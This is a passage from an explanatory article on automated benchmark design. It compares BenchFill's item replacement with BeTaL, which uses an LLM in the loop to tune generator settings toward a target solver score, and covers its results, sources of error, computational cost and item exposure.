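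The target could also be wrong. If some of the 12 models had already seen the leaked item, their answers would make it look easier than it is, and BenchFill would use that estimate as its target. The estimate should come from models trained before the leak.

The search would also need a limit on content, such as requiring the new item to use the same method. A high fidelity score, meaning that each model tends to get the same result on the old and new items, would be useful additional evidence.

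### BeTaL: tuning a generator to a target score

*Automating Benchmark Design* (Dsouza, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2025) describes BeTaL (Benchmark Tuning with an LLM-in-the-loop), which adjusts the settings of a program that generates items instead of rewriting items one by one. A person supplies the program, a list of settings with their permitted values, and a target such as a 50% success rate. A language model called the designer proposes settings, the program generates a batch of problems, and a second model, o4-mini, tries to solve them. The designer receives o4-mini's score and proposes new settings. After ten rounds, BeTaL returns the settings whose score came closest to the target.

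Dsouza and colleagues tried three kinds of problem:

| Task | What the solver does | Some of the settings |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic sequences | Finds the operations that turn one number into another | Length of the sequence, choice of operations, size of the starting number |
| Spatial reasoning | Works out where particles on a board end up after a series of moves and turns | Size of the board, number and kinds of moves |
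| Airline service | Handles bookings with software tools, in a version of the benchmark τ-bench | Number of actions, passengers and bags |

In the arithmetic task, 3 might become 72 by doubling, squaring and doubling again. Each operation combines the current number with itself, so subtraction always gives 0. A long sequence that includes a subtraction can therefore end at 0, which the solver can reach in one step. With a template that recorded only the sequence's length, this problem would count as hard. BeTaL can catch such mistakes because it tries the settings on a real solver.

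The designers' choices in the spatial task also make sense. To lower the difficulty, they used smaller boards and fewer moves, and in particular kept the board itself still, since moving it moves every particle on it.

For each task, the researchers set targets of 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%. They then generated new problems with the chosen settings and measured how far o4-mini's score was from the target. These are the average misses, in percentage points, with GPT-5 as the designer:

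| Method | Arithmetic | Spatial | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeTaL | 9.0 | 5.3 | 13.2 |
| Random search that reuses good settings | 13.1 | 8.4 | 21.3 |
| Ten proposals, best chosen by trying them on o4-mini | 11.7 | 30.3 | 20.8 |
| Ten proposals, best chosen by a trained predictor | 22.2 | 31.2 | 16.7 |
| A single proposal, no feedback | 28.3 | 45.3 | 23.6 |

The bottom row comes closest to asking for a difficulty level by name. GPT-5's unaided proposals were worse than random settings on two of the three tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 did better unaided, but it missed the target by 12 points on the arithmetic and airline tasks and by 26 on the spatial task.

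BeTaL improves on the best baseline in each column above by 1.3- to 1.6-fold, less than the two- to fourfold improvement over the baselines that Dsouza and colleagues describe. They repeated each experiment only three times, and the uncertainty is large. For example, the 95% interval for the spatial result is 5.3 plus or minus 12.8 points. Feedback seems to work much better than a single proposal, but its advantage over a well-organised random search is less certain.

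BeTaL tested its winning settings on new problems, so its results also show the selection error that BenchFill's leave out. Across three designers and three tasks, the average gap from the target was 4.7 points during the search and 8.7 points on the new problems. The gap grew in eight of the nine cases. With GPT-5 on the spatial task, it rose from 0.4 to 5.3 points.

Part of this growth is due to chance in the second measurement. The new airline tests had only 50 problems, so even perfectly chosen settings would miss the four targets by nearly 5 points on average. The arithmetic searches were even noisier because each round used ten problems, so the score could move only in steps of 10 points.

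A target score fixes only the average of a batch, so individual problems can still range from trivial to impossible. The score is also specific to o4-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash got similar results on the airline problems, but their scores were further from the targets on the other two tasks.

The list of settings limits which difficulty targets BeTaL can reach. When Claude Opus 4.1 wrote its own list for the airline task, with additions such as how cooperative the customer is, BeTaL could come within 2 points of the medium and hard targets. It missed the easier targets by as much as 24 points, compared with 16 for the human-written list.

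### Cost and exposure

BenchFill takes a lot of computation for each item. In the AIME benchmarks, a search that uses all eight rounds can require 128 × 12 × 32 = 49,152 answers to long mathematics problems, and replacing all 30 problems could take nearly 1.5 million. With four attempts per model instead of 32, as on IFEval, the limit is 6,144 answers per item, though many searches on either benchmark will stop sooner.

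A test maker could avoid most of this work by screening first. Estimating the difficulty of 128 candidates from 48 answers each, then retesting the best five with 384 fresh answers each, would take 8,064 answers. The fresh answers would also remove most of the selection error.

BeTaL's searches used between 100 and 2,500 answers from one model for each target difficulty. The test maker can then use the settings found to generate any number of problems, much as ETS calibrated a template once and applied the result to all its items. However, BeTaL doesn't estimate the difficulty of individual problems, and the test maker first needs a program that can generate them and work out the correct answers. Such programs are feasible for moves on a board but much harder to write for questions about history or law.

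The two methods also differ in how much they expose new items. BenchFill has to test each item on models before adding it to the benchmark. Its 12 models are open-weight, so a test maker can run them privately, and answering a question does not by itself add it to a model's training data. But GPT-5.4 checks every candidate, so the items reach an outside company. BenchFill's developers also published their extended versions of four mathematics benchmarks, so later models may be trained on those items.

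With BeTaL, the test maker can throw away the trial batches and generate problems no model has seen for the real test. But the template is still exposed, as with the GRE item models, and the next batch may be easier for a model trained on practice problems from the same generator.
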